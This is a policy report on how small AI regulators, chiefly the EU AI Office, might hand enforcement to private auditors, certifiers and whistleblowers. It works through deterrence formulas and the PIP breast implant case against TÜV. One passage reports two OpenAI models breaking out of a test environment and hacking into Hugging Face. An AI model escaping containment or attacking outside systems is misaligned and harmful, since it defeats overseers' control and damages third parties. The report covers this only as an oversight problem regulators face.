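# Delegated enforcement: how a small regulator can use private parties to police the AI industry

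## Why small AI regulators hand work to private parties

Delegated enforcement is an arrangement in which the state gives private parties part of the work of finding, judging or pursuing violations. Governments have long used it in very different industries. In the European Union, private certifiers called notified bodies approve medical devices and other risky products before companies may sell them. In the United States, employees of Boeing and other manufacturers, called designees, sign off aircraft for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). American qui tam law lets a whistleblower sue a company that has cheated the government, in the government's name, and keep a share of the money recovered.

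In 2026, American legislators and officials began to apply delegated enforcement to artificial intelligence by introducing private audits of AI developers. Much of the case for doing so is that the public bodies overseeing advanced AI are small relative to both the companies and the job of overseeing them.

### How many people oversee advanced AI

The best-documented of these bodies is the European AI Office, which opened in 2024 as part of the European Commission. It alone enforces the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told a member of the European Parliament in 2026 that the Office had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The size of the safety unit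 matters more here because that unit deals with the most capable models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted slightly fewer people there in late July, and Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, put it at about 40 in October.

The Commission had planned for the Office to open with more than 140 staff, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024). Six months after it opened, the German MEP Axel Voss counted around 85, of whom about 30 worked on the AI Act itself. So the Office took most of two years to reach its planned starting size. McNeil's *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team* (2026) reported that 38 more staff are coming, and the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised roughly 40 enforcement posts for 2027, if the budget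 allows. These may well be the same posts.

National authorities enforce most of the Act's rules on particular AI systems, such as those sold for high-risk uses. Each member state has to give its authorities adequate money, staff and infrastructure, as artificialintelligenceact.eu explains, and had to name them by 2 August 2025. A state has to choose an authority before it can staff it, and some states were slow to choose. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that one week before the deadline, 13 of the 27 states had not announced their choice and 21 had not submitted an implementing law. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026) reports that the Commission's list of national contact points had eight entries by March 2026.

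The American counterpart is a centre inside the Commerce Department. It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and by November 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). A bill that a House committee approved in June would authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed $100 million. He then withdrew the proposal, conceding that nobody could yet say how much the centre needs. New York, California and Illinois are adding their own supervision.

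Britain has gone furthest in hiring. Its AI Security Institute had around 250 staff in August 2025, about 90 of them technical, and initial funding of £100 million, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The same article put the EU AI Office's budget at €46.5 million, less than half as much. But the British institute studies models and had no AI law to enforce. The EU AI Office, which can impose fines, has a much smaller technical team.

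Christoph (2026) estimates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that a fine of 3 percent of worldwide turnover, the maximum for a provider of general-purpose models, would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. That implies turnover above €300 billion a year, so Alphabet takes in the AI Office's whole budget in less than an hour and a half. Most of that money has nothing to do with training AI models, but it pays for the lawyers and engineers who deal with the regulator.

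By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed the Code of Practice, which sets out how providers of general-purpose models can meet their duties under the Act. A safety unit of 40 comes to about one and a half officials per signatory. This ratio is crude because it includes signatories whose models aren't powerful enough to concern the unit. It also leaves out the work created by non-signatories, which the Commission has told to expect more questions. Meta was still a non-signatory as of May 2026.

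Meanwhile, the models keep changing. In March 2026, Marcelin cited GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Mistral Large 3 as examples of general-purpose models. Within months, alarm in the European Parliament over Anthropic's Mythos model had prompted the question Virkkunen was answering, and by late July OpenAI's flagship model was Sol.

### Why hiring does not close the gap

Pay makes it hard for small regulators to hire technical staff. AI Office vacancies in 2025 offered lightly taxed salaries between $55,000 and $120,000, according to Transformer. Technical staff at the leading AI companies can easily earn $1 million or more, and a few earn hundreds of millions. CAISI's entire 2026 appropriation would pay for ten people at $1 million each.

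Public hiring rules also make it harder to recruit. The AI Office may employ only EU citizens, is under political pressure to balance 27 nationalities, and takes months to make an offer, so candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The posts for 2027 start with one-year contracts, which the Commission can extend to six years in total. European specialists also tend to move to the United States for the pay, or to prefer London or Paris to Brussels. At least two members of the AI Office left for the British institute in 2025.

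Some of this is a political choice. The British institute pays above normal civil service rates, takes applicants of nearly any nationality for many technical roles, and grew to about 250 people within two years. A government that copied it would do better than Brussels has, but it would still compete with AI companies for the small pool of people who understand how those companies train and test frontier models, the most capable ones of the day.

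The scarcity of experts also limits delegation, a limit its supporters sometimes overlook. Christoph describes the group of independent evaluators who could assess a frontier model as even smaller than the AI Office's unit. An audit firm can pay what it likes and hire from anywhere, so delegation lets a government use experts it could never hire itself. But it doesn't increase the number of experts, at least at first.

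More staff would also not help much without access to the systems. A frontier model sits on its developer's servers, and the developer's internal test results are confidential. The NTIA's *Regulatory Enforcement* (2024), a chapter of the US Commerce Department agency's report on AI accountability, cites an analysis in which Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution found that many US agencies lacked both the authority to subpoena models and data and the technical ability to audit them. Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could only ask for such material. It can now compel companies to hand it over, and it sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

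Even a legal right to documents helps only an official who knows what to ask for. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Uuk adds that the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so it was unclear whether the AI Office could act on the incident at all. An outside auditor with a standing contract might have been on site, and the developer's own engineers certainly were.

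Finally, the work grows while the regulator recruits. A set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the AI Office's new powers began. According to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, the amendments made the Office solely responsible for AI systems whose provider also built the underlying general-purpose model, such as a chatbot that runs on its maker's own model. Voss has asked for at least 200 people in the compliance and safety units, and the think tank Pour Demain has asked for 160 supervisors of general-purpose models by 2030. Either number would be a great improvement, but the Office would still have to pick its cases because it couldn't examine every important model before the next one replaced it.

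### The five tasks of enforcement

Enforcement involves five separate tasks: setting the standard, gathering evidence of what a company did, judging that evidence against the standard, imposing a sanction, and hearing the company's appeal.

The EU's rules for general-purpose models show how the five fit together:

1. The EU's legislators set the standard in the AI Act, and the Code of Practice fills in detail.
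2. The AI Office gathers evidence. It can demand documents, and where these are not enough it can evaluate the model itself, through a programming interface or down to the source code. It may appoint independent experts to help.
3. The Commission judges whether the provider has broken the rules.
4. The Commission can order changes, take the model off the European market, or fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.
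5. The company can challenge a fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union.

The second and third tasks, evidence and judgement, take most of the skilled labour. A few lawyers can draft a fine, but finding out whether a model can help someone build a weapon takes a team of specialists, who have to start again for each new model. So it makes sense that governments mostly delegate these two tasks and keep the rest.

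An outside certifier can both inspect AI systems and, in effect, sanction their providers. Under the AI Act, a national authority designates a private certifier to assess certain high-risk systems before their providers may sell them. If the certifier refuses approval, the provider can't sell the system, which is a sanction in practice although no official has imposed one. A separate public authority still imposes fines and checks products after they go on sale.

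An agency can also have a company's own employee inspect for the state. The employee already knows the product and the engineers and sees the confidential files. The agency accepts the employee's findings in place of its own inspector's, while the company keeps paying the employee's salary.

Private litigants find a violation, often because they work at the company, and pursue it in court. They gather evidence and ask for a penalty, and a judge decides whether the company broke the law and what it must pay. Nobody appoints them in advance, and they usually act after the damage is done.

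| Task | Outside certifier | Company employee acting for the state | Private litigant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the standard | No | No | No |
| Gathering evidence | Yes, by inspecting the product or firm | Yes, from inside the firm | Yes, often from inside knowledge |
| Judging it | Yes | Yes, within limits the agency sets | No, the court does |
| Imposing a sanction | Only by refusing or withdrawing approval | Only by refusing to sign | No, but can ask the court for one |
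| Hearing appeals | No | No | No |

The first row simplifies what happens in practice. Legal standards often use vague terms, such as "adequate" or "state of the art", and whoever applies them every day ends up deciding part of what they mean. For example, a certifier that accepts a weak test from one customer will find it hard to refuse the same test from the next.

In this report, a checker is any private party that inspects a firm or product for a regulator's purposes, whether a certifier, an auditor or a designated employee. A private litigant is a delegate of the state but not a checker. People who only send in tips barely count as delegates. For example, the AI Office now runs a confidential Whistleblower Tool for people who work with AI providers, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Its users supply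 evidence, and the Office does everything else.

### Accreditation, conflict of interest and capture

Accreditation is a decision by the state or its agent that a checker is competent and independent enough to do the work. Some laws call it designation or licensing. For example, a testing company that wants to assess high-risk AI systems in the EU applies to a national notifying authority. If the authority finds the company fit, it designates the company and informs the Commission and the other member states, and the company becomes a notified body.

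A state that accredits private inspectors no longer needs enough experts to inspect every product, but it still needs enough to tell a good inspector from a bad one, and both jobs can require the same scarce people. Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* quoted one person who warned, before the deadline for naming national authorities, that the authorities would need "some real experts" just to understand what companies were telling them. Delegation does not remove that need, because an authority that cannot follow an AI company's explanation will also struggle to follow an auditor's.

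A checker has a conflict of interest when it stands to gain from a particular answer. Suppose an auditor examines an AI developer's safety tests while hoping to sell the same developer a large consulting contract. Even an honest auditor has a conflict here, because a harsh report could cost it money. The AI Act tries to prevent the most obvious cases by requiring notified bodies to be independent of the companies whose systems they assess.

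A regulator or checker is captured when it serves the firms it is supposed to police. Capture shows in conduct over time, whereas a conflict of interest is only a motive. For example, a captured agency might let the largest developer draft its test, accept the developer's own results, and drop an inspection whenever the developer complains. Conflicts of interest often lead to capture, but a regulator with no financial conflict can also be captured because it understands less than the firms do. Its officials may rely on the firms for all their information and come to see the industry as the firms see it. This is a particular danger for a small AI regulator.

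Governments can also put pressure on their regulators. Staff at the American centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), and the request raised concerns about the centre's independence. Whether this political control helps the industry depends on what the White House wants. A government that pressures its regulator can also influence which private checkers the regulator chooses.

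### How it differs from self-regulation and voluntary audits

Under self-regulation, companies write their own rules and judge whether they have followed them. An AI developer does this when it publishes a safety policy and has its own staff decide whether a new model satisfies it. The FAA's designees also work for the company they inspect, but they apply the government's standard, with permission that the FAA can revoke.

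In a voluntary audit, the developer hires an outside testing firm before a release, agrees with it on what to examine, and receives a report. The developer can then keep the findings private, release the model regardless, or pick a different firm next time. No public authority has confirmed that the testers are competent, and alarming findings have no legal consequences. Such audits can still be useful, since a developer that wants to know about its model's flaws has good reason to commission a tough one, but they are a poor check on a developer that would prefer not to know.

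The EU's Code of Practice has features of both self-regulation and government regulation. Companies helped develop it and signing is optional, but the duties behind it bind every provider of general-purpose models, including those that refuse to sign, and the Commission can fine a provider that breaches them. Companies that sign get more trust from the Commission and fewer requests for information, but neither they nor any private checker gets to decide whether they have complied.

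## When checks by a private party deter violations

A private checker can prevent violations because a firm that expects the checker to catch it may decide to obey. Whether the firm obeys depends on a few quantities that combine in a simple formula.

The algebra goes back to a 1968 essay by the economist Gary Becker, reprinted in a 1974 collection as *Crime and Punishment*. Becker assumed that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. The state can discourage them by raising the probability of conviction or the punishment. If an offender is indifferent to risk, only the product of the two matters, so a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine deters as much as a 50 percent chance of a $200,000 fine. Police and courts are expensive, while a fine costs society almost nothing beyond collection. In this simplest case, the cheapest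 policy is to catch very few offenders and impose enormous fines on them. Becker didn't think this case was typical. Data on seven serious crimes suggested that offenders responded more to the probability than to the punishment, which in this theory means that they like risk.

### The firm's decision

Suppose a firm saves S by violating a rule, for example by skipping a safety test, and pays a penalty F if the regulator finds out. If P is the probability of that, the firm expects to pay P·F, and it complies when

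P·F > S

A regulator that relies on a checker finds out in two steps. The checker has to spot the violation, with probability d, and then report it truthfully, with probability h. An insider, such as an employee, may also report it independently, with probability w. The regulator stays ignorant only if both routes fail, so

P = 1 − (1 − d·h)(1 − w)

In an invented example, the firm saves $50 million by violating the rule, the penalty is $100 million, and the checker spots 60 percent of violations.

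| Situation | h | w | P | Expected penalty | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest checker, no insider | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | $60m | Comply |
| Checker reports half of what it spots | 0.5 | 0 | 0.30 | $30m | Violate |
| The same checker, plus an insider | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.51 | $51m | Comply |

In the last row, neither the checker nor the insider would deter the firm alone, since each produces an expected penalty of only $30 million. To deter the firm without the insider, the checker has to report more than 83 percent of the violations it spots, but 48 percent is enough with the insider. This only works if the two are independent, because an employee who speaks up only after the checker has reported a violation adds nothing to P.

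Repeated inspections also raise P. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who inspects 8 of a firm's 20 data-protection controls each year and spots 80 percent of the deficiencies in those 8. The auditor has a 32 percent chance of catching a particular deficiency in one audit and about a 69 percent chance over three. The same source recommends improving detection or choosing the controls better rather than hiring more auditors. This advice is about cost, because inspecting a quarter more controls raises the probability as much as spotting a quarter more of the deficiencies in the controls inspected.

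The regulator could also leave the half-honest checker alone and raise the penalty above $167 million, which would restore deterrence. This is Becker's cheap solution, and it can fail when the regulator decides afresh each time whether to inspect. If firms always complied, inspections would waste money, so the regulator would stop and firms would start violating again. The two sides settle where the firm is indifferent between complying and violating. With an honest checker, this happens when the regulator orders an inspection 83 percent of the time. If the fine doubles to $200 million, 42 percent is enough. The violation rate depends on the inspector's costs and rewards, so the higher fine reduces inspections but not violations. Economists call this the "paradox of penalties". *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies it to one AI model auditing another, notes that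 researchers still dispute how well it holds up with repeated encounters and many players.

The paradox depends on the inspector being free to stop inspecting. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) explains that the simple condition P·F > S applies again if a regulator commits to an inspection rate that firms can observe. If the rate is hidden, firms respond to the rate they believe in, which may be lower. I think the need for a visible commitment is one of the better arguments for requiring private audits by law. A safety unit of forty people can't credibly promise to inspect every developer every year, because the next emergency may take all its staff. A statute that requires each developer to hire an auditor every year can make annual inspections credible without relying on the unit's staff.

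### The checker's decision

So far the checker's honesty has been a fixed number, but a checker may have a conflict of interest. Let V be the future fees that a harsh report would cost it. Against this, the regulator can back-check a share b of reports, which means repeating the inspection itself or hiring someone else to do so. If a back-check exposes a lie, the checker loses L, through fines, lost customers or lost accreditation. It is honest when

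b·L > V

If V is $5 million and L is $40 million, the regulator has to back-check more than 12.5 percent of reports. Delegation saves public labour because the regulator does about an eighth of the inspections and gets honest reports on the rest.

The 12.5 percent figure assumes that a back-check always exposes a lie. If the regulator's inspectors spot only 60 percent of violations, as the checker does, the required share rises to 21 percent. The share also depends heavily on V, the value of the customer's future fees. Even if back-checks always expose lies, the regulator has to repeat half of all inspections when V is $20 million, and repeating all of them isn't enough when V is more than $40 million. An accounting firm with a thousand clients would risk all of them by lying to keep one. A testing company with only three AI developers as customers has much less reason to be honest, because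 losing one of them could be almost as bad as losing its accreditation.

Checkers differ in what they stand to lose, so h can be a fraction. If half of the checkers value their customer at more than b·L, about half of the violations that checkers spot go unreported.

The checker also chooses how hard to look, so d is not fixed either. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which governments license private checkers and AI companies must hire one. In the simulation, 50 checkers and 50 companies gradually copy the strategies that earn the most. A checker can invest in good tools and staff, which costs more than it earns, or do a poor job cheaply. Companies see which kind of checker they face before deciding how safe to be.

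Paying checkers a bounty for each unsafe company they catch fails in this model. Companies behave safely once they see a good checker, so the checker catches nobody and earns nothing, and checkers stop investing in detection. Bova and colleagues recommend always paying checkers, except when the government finds that they missed something they should have caught. The lost payment works like L in the formula above, and this penalty depends on the government being able to discover what its checkers missed. The objection to bounties is weaker for insiders, who often already know about the violation and don't have to invest in finding it.

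### What the formulas leave out

Whether a firm is deterred depends on the penalty and the money it would save by violating the rules, not on the harm to everyone else. This is tolerable when an occasional violation does limited damage. But when a violation could cause a catastrophe, deterring most firms most of the time is not enough, and no fine afterwards would make up for the harm. Governments often deal with such risks by requiring approval before a product goes on sale.

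Some firms can't pay the full fine. If the firm in the example has only $70 million, the expected penalty under an honest checker falls from $60 million to $42 million, and the firm violates. A start-up racing to release a model may have little to lose, even if the fine is many times its value.

Some violations cannot yet be measured. Suppose a rule forbids releasing a model that would deceive its users in rare situations, and no reliable test for this exists. Both d and the chance that a back-check exposes anything are then close to zero, so honest and dishonest checkers will produce the same reassuring reports.

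Collusion is a harder problem than a checker's fear of losing a customer. Once the checker in the example has spotted the violation, an honest report costs the firm $100 million. With back-checks at 12.5 percent, silence costs the firm an expected $12.5 million, so it could offer the checker up to $87.5 million to keep quiet, while lying costs the checker only an expected $5 million. Back-checks deter the bribe only when the checker's expected loss, b·L, exceeds the firm's expected saving, (1 − b)·F. In the example, that requires repeating 71 percent of inspections. A $200 million fine would raise the figure to 83 percent, because a larger fine makes silence more valuable to the firm. Criminal penalties for bribery help by raising L, and an insider who might expose the deal also helps.

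Honest mistakes weaken deterrence as well. If a checker wrongly accuses compliant firms 15 percent of the time, a firm that obeys still faces an expected penalty of $15 million. Breaking the rules then raises its expected penalty by only $45 million, less than the $50 million the firm saves by violating.

### Sanctions that escalate

The formulas also assume that every firm decides whether to comply by weighing its gains against its losses. The legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite thought only a minority of firms behave this way, but enough to matter. Their book *Responsive Regulation* (1992) cites an estimate by the US agency that controlled prices during the Second World War that about 20 percent of firms would obey any rule unconditionally and 5 percent would try to evade it. The other 75 percent would probably obey as long as the threat to the dishonest 5 percent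 was credible. A regulator that treats every firm as a cheat insults the willing ones and teaches them to resist, but one that trusts every firm rewards the cheats.

One way to deter violations is a strategy from game theory called tit for tat, in which the regulator starts by cooperating, punishes a firm that cheats, and forgives it when it reforms. A pollution game devised by the political scientist John Scholz illustrates it. If both sides cooperate, the firm removes 100 tons of sulphur at a cost of $2 million. If the firm evades the rules while the regulator stays lenient, it removes 50 tons at a cost of $1 million. If the regulator enforces every rule to the letter and the firm does the minimum, it removes 75 tons at a cost of $3 million, which is worse for both than cooperation. A firm that expects to deal with the same regulator for years has a reason not to cheat for a quick gain,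 because the regulator will retaliate.

In practice this becomes an enforcement pyramid. Most cases stay at the bottom, where the regulator persuades. If that fails, it sends a warning letter, then imposes civil penalties, then prosecutes, then suspends the firm's licence and finally revokes it. Ayres and Braithwaite argue that severe sanctions at the top let a regulator rely more on persuasion at the bottom, and that the steps in between are essential. A regulator that can only punish a firm by closing it down will rarely dare to do so, and firms know this. In the formula, F is only as large as the penalty the regulator would actually impose.

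The evidence that strong enforcement powers can deter violations even when rarely used is suggestive at best. In a study of 96 Australian agencies, one group had enormous powers and almost never used them, but the data couldn't show whether those agencies achieved their goals.

The critics mostly accept that a regulator needs both persuasion and punishment. *Really Responsive Regulation* (Baldwin and Black, 2008) collects their objections and adds some from the authors' own research for the British environment department. Climbing the enforcement pyramid step by step makes little sense for potentially catastrophic risks, where the regulator may have to start near the top. Some regulators meet a firm too rarely to play tit for tat. Others share a field with several agencies, so firms receive confused signals. The legal scholar Karen Yeung argues that the approach can be unfair, since a firm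 that causes great harm and then cooperates may be punished less than one that refuses to cooperate over a minor violation.

For a small regulator, though, I think Baldwin and Black's most damaging point is that responsive regulation explains how to react to a violation but gives much less guidance on finding one. A well-designed enforcement pyramid can't make up for a very low chance of detection. In their example of sea fishing, inspectors reach only a small proportion of boats, and nobody can work out how many infringements they miss.

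*Why was the enforcement pyramid so influential?* (2013) reports that escalation has also proved hard to carry out, and suggests that officials liked the pyramid partly because it endorsed their professional discretion. John Braithwaite later changed the approach so that regulators still begin by negotiating but then choose a response to suit the firm, with deterrence for calculating firms and loss of licence for incompetent or irrational ones. His website lists later studies as evidence that responsive regulation works, including a 2016 systematic review of research on deterring corporate crime.

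### Who watches the regulator

Tit for tat works best when the same people deal with each other for years, but such relationships also make corruption easier. Ayres and Braithwaite saw this as the central difficulty of their proposal. The Australian agencies were more likely to avoid prosecuting when they regulated few companies in a single industry, sent the same inspectors back to the same firms, and recruited from the industry. This pattern could reflect healthy cooperation or capture. A regulator of frontier AI developers is likely to meet most of these conditions. The traditional remedy is to rotate inspectors between firms, but that is hard when only a few people understand the technology.

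Capture of the regulator undermines deterrence even if every checker is honest. The formulas assume that the regulator punishes every violation it learns of. If a captured regulator acts on only 60 percent of reports, the penalty a firm expects under an honest checker falls from $60 million to $36 million, which is too little to deter it.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed bringing in a third party, an arrangement they called tripartism. A public-interest group, such as a trade union in workplace safety or an environmental group in pollution control, would see everything the regulator sees, sit in on its negotiations with the firm, and have the same right to sue or prosecute as the regulator. Their earlier article, *Tripartism* (1991), compares this right to qui tam.

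In this model, capture is a change in what the regulator wants. An uncaptured regulator cares only about its public goal, and a fully captured one cares only about the firm's profit. Lobbying moves the regulator towards caring about profit. Some movement can be good, because a regulator that gives no weight to a firm's costs may punish a cooperative firm for technicalities. Capture is harmful when it leads the regulator to tolerate cheating. Under tripartism, a firm that wants this tolerance has to win over both the regulator and every group with the power to sue. With five such groups, each as expensive to win over as the regulator, the firm has to spend six times as much for the same gain. New groups can also form if the existing ones are won over.

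The groups are less effective as a second check on the checker. If they see only the regulator's files, they can expose a regulator that ignores a bad report, but they can't find a violation that the checker missed or concealed. They count as an independent w in the formula only if they have their own sources.

*Self‐interest and responsive regulation* argues that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how many subtle ways interest groups can influence regulation, and that their proposals are therefore unlikely to serve the general welfare. Baldwin and Black summarise the views of other critics, who warn that interest groups could become "shadow regulators", that people will dispute whom the groups represent, and that three-way negotiations will deadlock.

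In an early study of workplace safety enforcement in 34 American states, Scholz found that labour involvement made enforcement less effective. Ayres and Braithwaite replied that Scholz had measured involvement by complaints per worker, which may rise because enforcement is bad. They also argued that groups behave like zealots mainly when regulators shut them out, since they can then win only symbolic victories. This is plausible, but they described their case for tripartism as "purely theoretical" and called for practical trials. Anyone running a trial in AI would have to decide whether a campaign group should see a developer's confidential test results, some of which could help an attacker.

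## Licensed outside certifiers: notified bodies in the European Union

For decades the EU has relied on notified bodies to check products that can injure people, such as medical implants, lifts and gas appliances. Most of these bodies are commercial companies, and the manufacturer pays for its own inspection. Whether they stay honest therefore depends on whether b·L > V, where b is how often somebody repeats their work, L is how much they lose when a bad certificate is discovered, and V is the fees they would lose by refusing to issue it.

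### From standard to CE mark

EU product laws set requirements in general terms, such as that an implant must not endanger the patient. Such requirements can't be tested directly, so the Commission asks the European standards organisations to turn them into measurements and procedures. These organisations are private associations whose committees consist largely of experts from the industry concerned. A finished standard becomes a harmonised standard once the Commission has published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a product built to the standard meets the matching legal requirements. A manufacturer may use another method but must prove that it is good enough.

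Next, the testing company needs accreditation from the notifying authority in its own country, which examines its staff, procedures, insurance and independence from manufacturers before designating it. The designation covers only certain types of product but holds throughout the EU, so a German body can approve a French implant for sale in Spain.

A manufacturer can choose any body with the right designation, in any member state. It signs a contract with the body and pays the fees, so the bodies compete for customers. Medical device law puts some limits on shopping around. A manufacturer can't apply to two bodies at once for the same assessment, and it has to tell a new body about any earlier application that it withdrew before a decision or that another body refused.

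The body then audits the manufacturer's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and inspecting products, and reads the technical files. For the riskiest products it examines the whole design. If everything is in order, it issues a certificate, which for a medical device lasts at most five years. The manufacturer then signs a declaration that the product complies and puts the CE mark on it, next to the body's four-digit number, without any approval from a public official.

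Once the product is on sale, the notified body conducts surveillance audits, at least once a year for medical devices. It can suspend, restrict or withdraw the certificate, and a manufacturer without a valid certificate has to stop selling the product. National market surveillance authorities can also take a product off the market, and the notifying authority can withdraw the designation of a notified body that does bad work.

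### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse, or PIP, made silicone breast implants in the south of France. Its certifier, the German testing group TÜV Rheinland, also used auditors from its French company. The approved design specified silicone gel from the American supplier NuSil. From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheap gel it made itself to save money.

TÜV had first approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007, according to *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court. After the EU moved breast implants into its highest risk class, PIP also had to submit the implant design. It did so on 25 February 2004, and TÜV approved the design 19 days later. Between October 1997 and January 2010, TÜV inspected PIP's premises 13 times without finding a breach, according to Le Quotidien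 du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*.

TÜV announced its visits in advance, and PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel whenever they heard an audit was coming. Announced visits can push d, the chance that the checker spots a violation, close to zero no matter how competent the auditors are.

PIP deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from its computerised records but didn't invent purchases of the approved gel, made by NuSil. The records therefore showed that it had bought no NuSil gel in 2004, a year in which it made about 20,000 of the implants. TÜV's auditors inspected the purchasing department at their audits from November 2004 to February 2009, and told criminal investigators that checking the supply of raw materials was one of the first steps in such an audit. But they didn't compare the amount of gel bought with the number of implants made. That comparison would have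 exposed the fraud, as would a call to NuSil.

Reports of ruptured implants rose at the end of 2009. On 16 and 17 March 2010, inspectors from the French health products agency visited PIP and found the wrong gel. Comparing this inspection with TÜV's 13 visits is a little unfair, since the agency had a warning that TÜV's auditors lacked for most of those years. The inspection was also the first time in the case that a public authority had, in effect, repeated the checker's work. PIP went into liquidation two weeks later.

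PIP sold almost a million of the implants worldwide between 2001 and 2010. Le Quotidien du Médecin puts the number of women affected at 400,000, most of them in Latin America. In France, 30,000 women were affected, and more than half had their implants removed. By 2015, French health authorities had recorded 7,500 women with leaking gel, inflammation or other problems. PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, was sentenced to four years in prison and fined €75,000 for fraud. He died in 2019.

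### Who pays when a certifier misses a fraud

Because PIP was bankrupt, the victims sued the certifier. One of them, Elisabeth Schmitt, had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's highest court what the medical device directive, the law in force at the time, required of a certifier.

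In its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced inspections, examine devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if evidence suggested that a device might not comply, the body had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that the notified body's work exists to protect patients, and that national law determines when patients can claim damages. The later cases therefore depended on whether TÜV had seen a warning sign.

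French courts took ten years to agree that TÜV was liable. The commercial court in Toulon found against it in 2013, the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence reversed this in 2015, and in 2018 the Cour de cassation quashed the reversal and sent the case to Paris. In a second group of cases, the Aix court ruled against TÜV. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) explains that a certifier's duty of vigilance grows when people already suspect that a type of product is risky, as they did with breast implants, so TÜV should have compared gel purchases with production. The court admitted the claims of 13,456 women and confirmed a provisional €3,000 each for anxiety. It rejected another 6,205 claims because the women's documents didn't show that they had the certified model. Three months later the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also found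 TÜV liable, but only for the period from September 2006, and awarded provisional payments of €3,000 to €6,000.

TÜV made a serious defence before the Cour de cassation. It argued that the comparison the judges wanted was complicated, because PIP made several kinds of implant, bought many raw materials, including other NuSil products, and might have been using up old stock. No auditor would try to reconcile all this without a reason for suspicion, and TÜV said it had none. Until 2007, PIP's implants ruptured about as often as those of other makers, roughly 0.04 percent of the time, and TÜV was not among those who received reports of ruptures. In its own account, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland adds that its task was to verify procedures, not to test implants, and that the criminal courts had recognised it as a victim of PIP's fraud.

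The Cour de cassation rejected the defence on 25 May 2023. TÜV's auditors admitted having checked purchasing records that showed a year of production without a single purchase of the approved gel. That was a warning sign, and TÜV should have responded with an unannounced visit. The ruling is consistent with the Schmitt judgment, but together they give certifiers a reason to check less. TÜV's auditors had to act because they had looked at the purchasing records, which they had no general duty to open, so a certifier that looks at less will see fewer warning signs and may owe patients less.

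The same court quashed the Aix judgment on the dates, because the Aix court had held TÜV responsible from April 2001, before the fraud began. In a companion ruling, *Pourvoi n° 22-11.541* (2023), the Cour de cassation faulted the Paris court for starting TÜV's responsibility too late. It sent both questions to the appeal court in Lyon. In two more judgments, in January and June 2024, it again held that the certifier could be liable (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, 2026).

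Individual damages are larger than the provisional payments. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) describes awards to 13 women ranging from €7,000 to just over €37,000 and averaging €16,555. If all 13,456 women in the Aix case received this average, TÜV would owe about €223 million. This L is far larger than any fees PIP could have paid. But more than 18 years passed between the November 2004 audit and the final ruling on TÜV's breach of duty, and a manager who signs certificates today may not worry much about a judgment two decades away. Even after the scandal, TÜV Rheinland obtained a designation under the stricter law that replaced the directive.

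### The Medical Device Regulation and its queue

That law is the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which the EU adopted in 2017 and has applied since May 2021. Several of its rules address the PIP failure. A notified body must visit each manufacturer without warning at least once every five years and test a sample of the products. For the riskiest devices, its annual audits must also check, where appropriate, that the quantity of raw material matches the number of finished devices. A lead auditor generally may not audit the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row.

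The MDR also changed who vets the certifiers. Under the old system, a single national authority decided whether a certifier was fit to issue certificates valid across the European market, so a lenient authority could let in weak certifiers. Now experts from the Commission and other member states join the assessment, which includes a visit to the applicant's premises. The EU began these joint assessments in 2013, after the scandal. The national authority must also back-check the certifier's work by reviewing an "appropriate number" of its assessments. The regulation does not specify a percentage, so a certifier cannot know the value of b and may guess that it is low.

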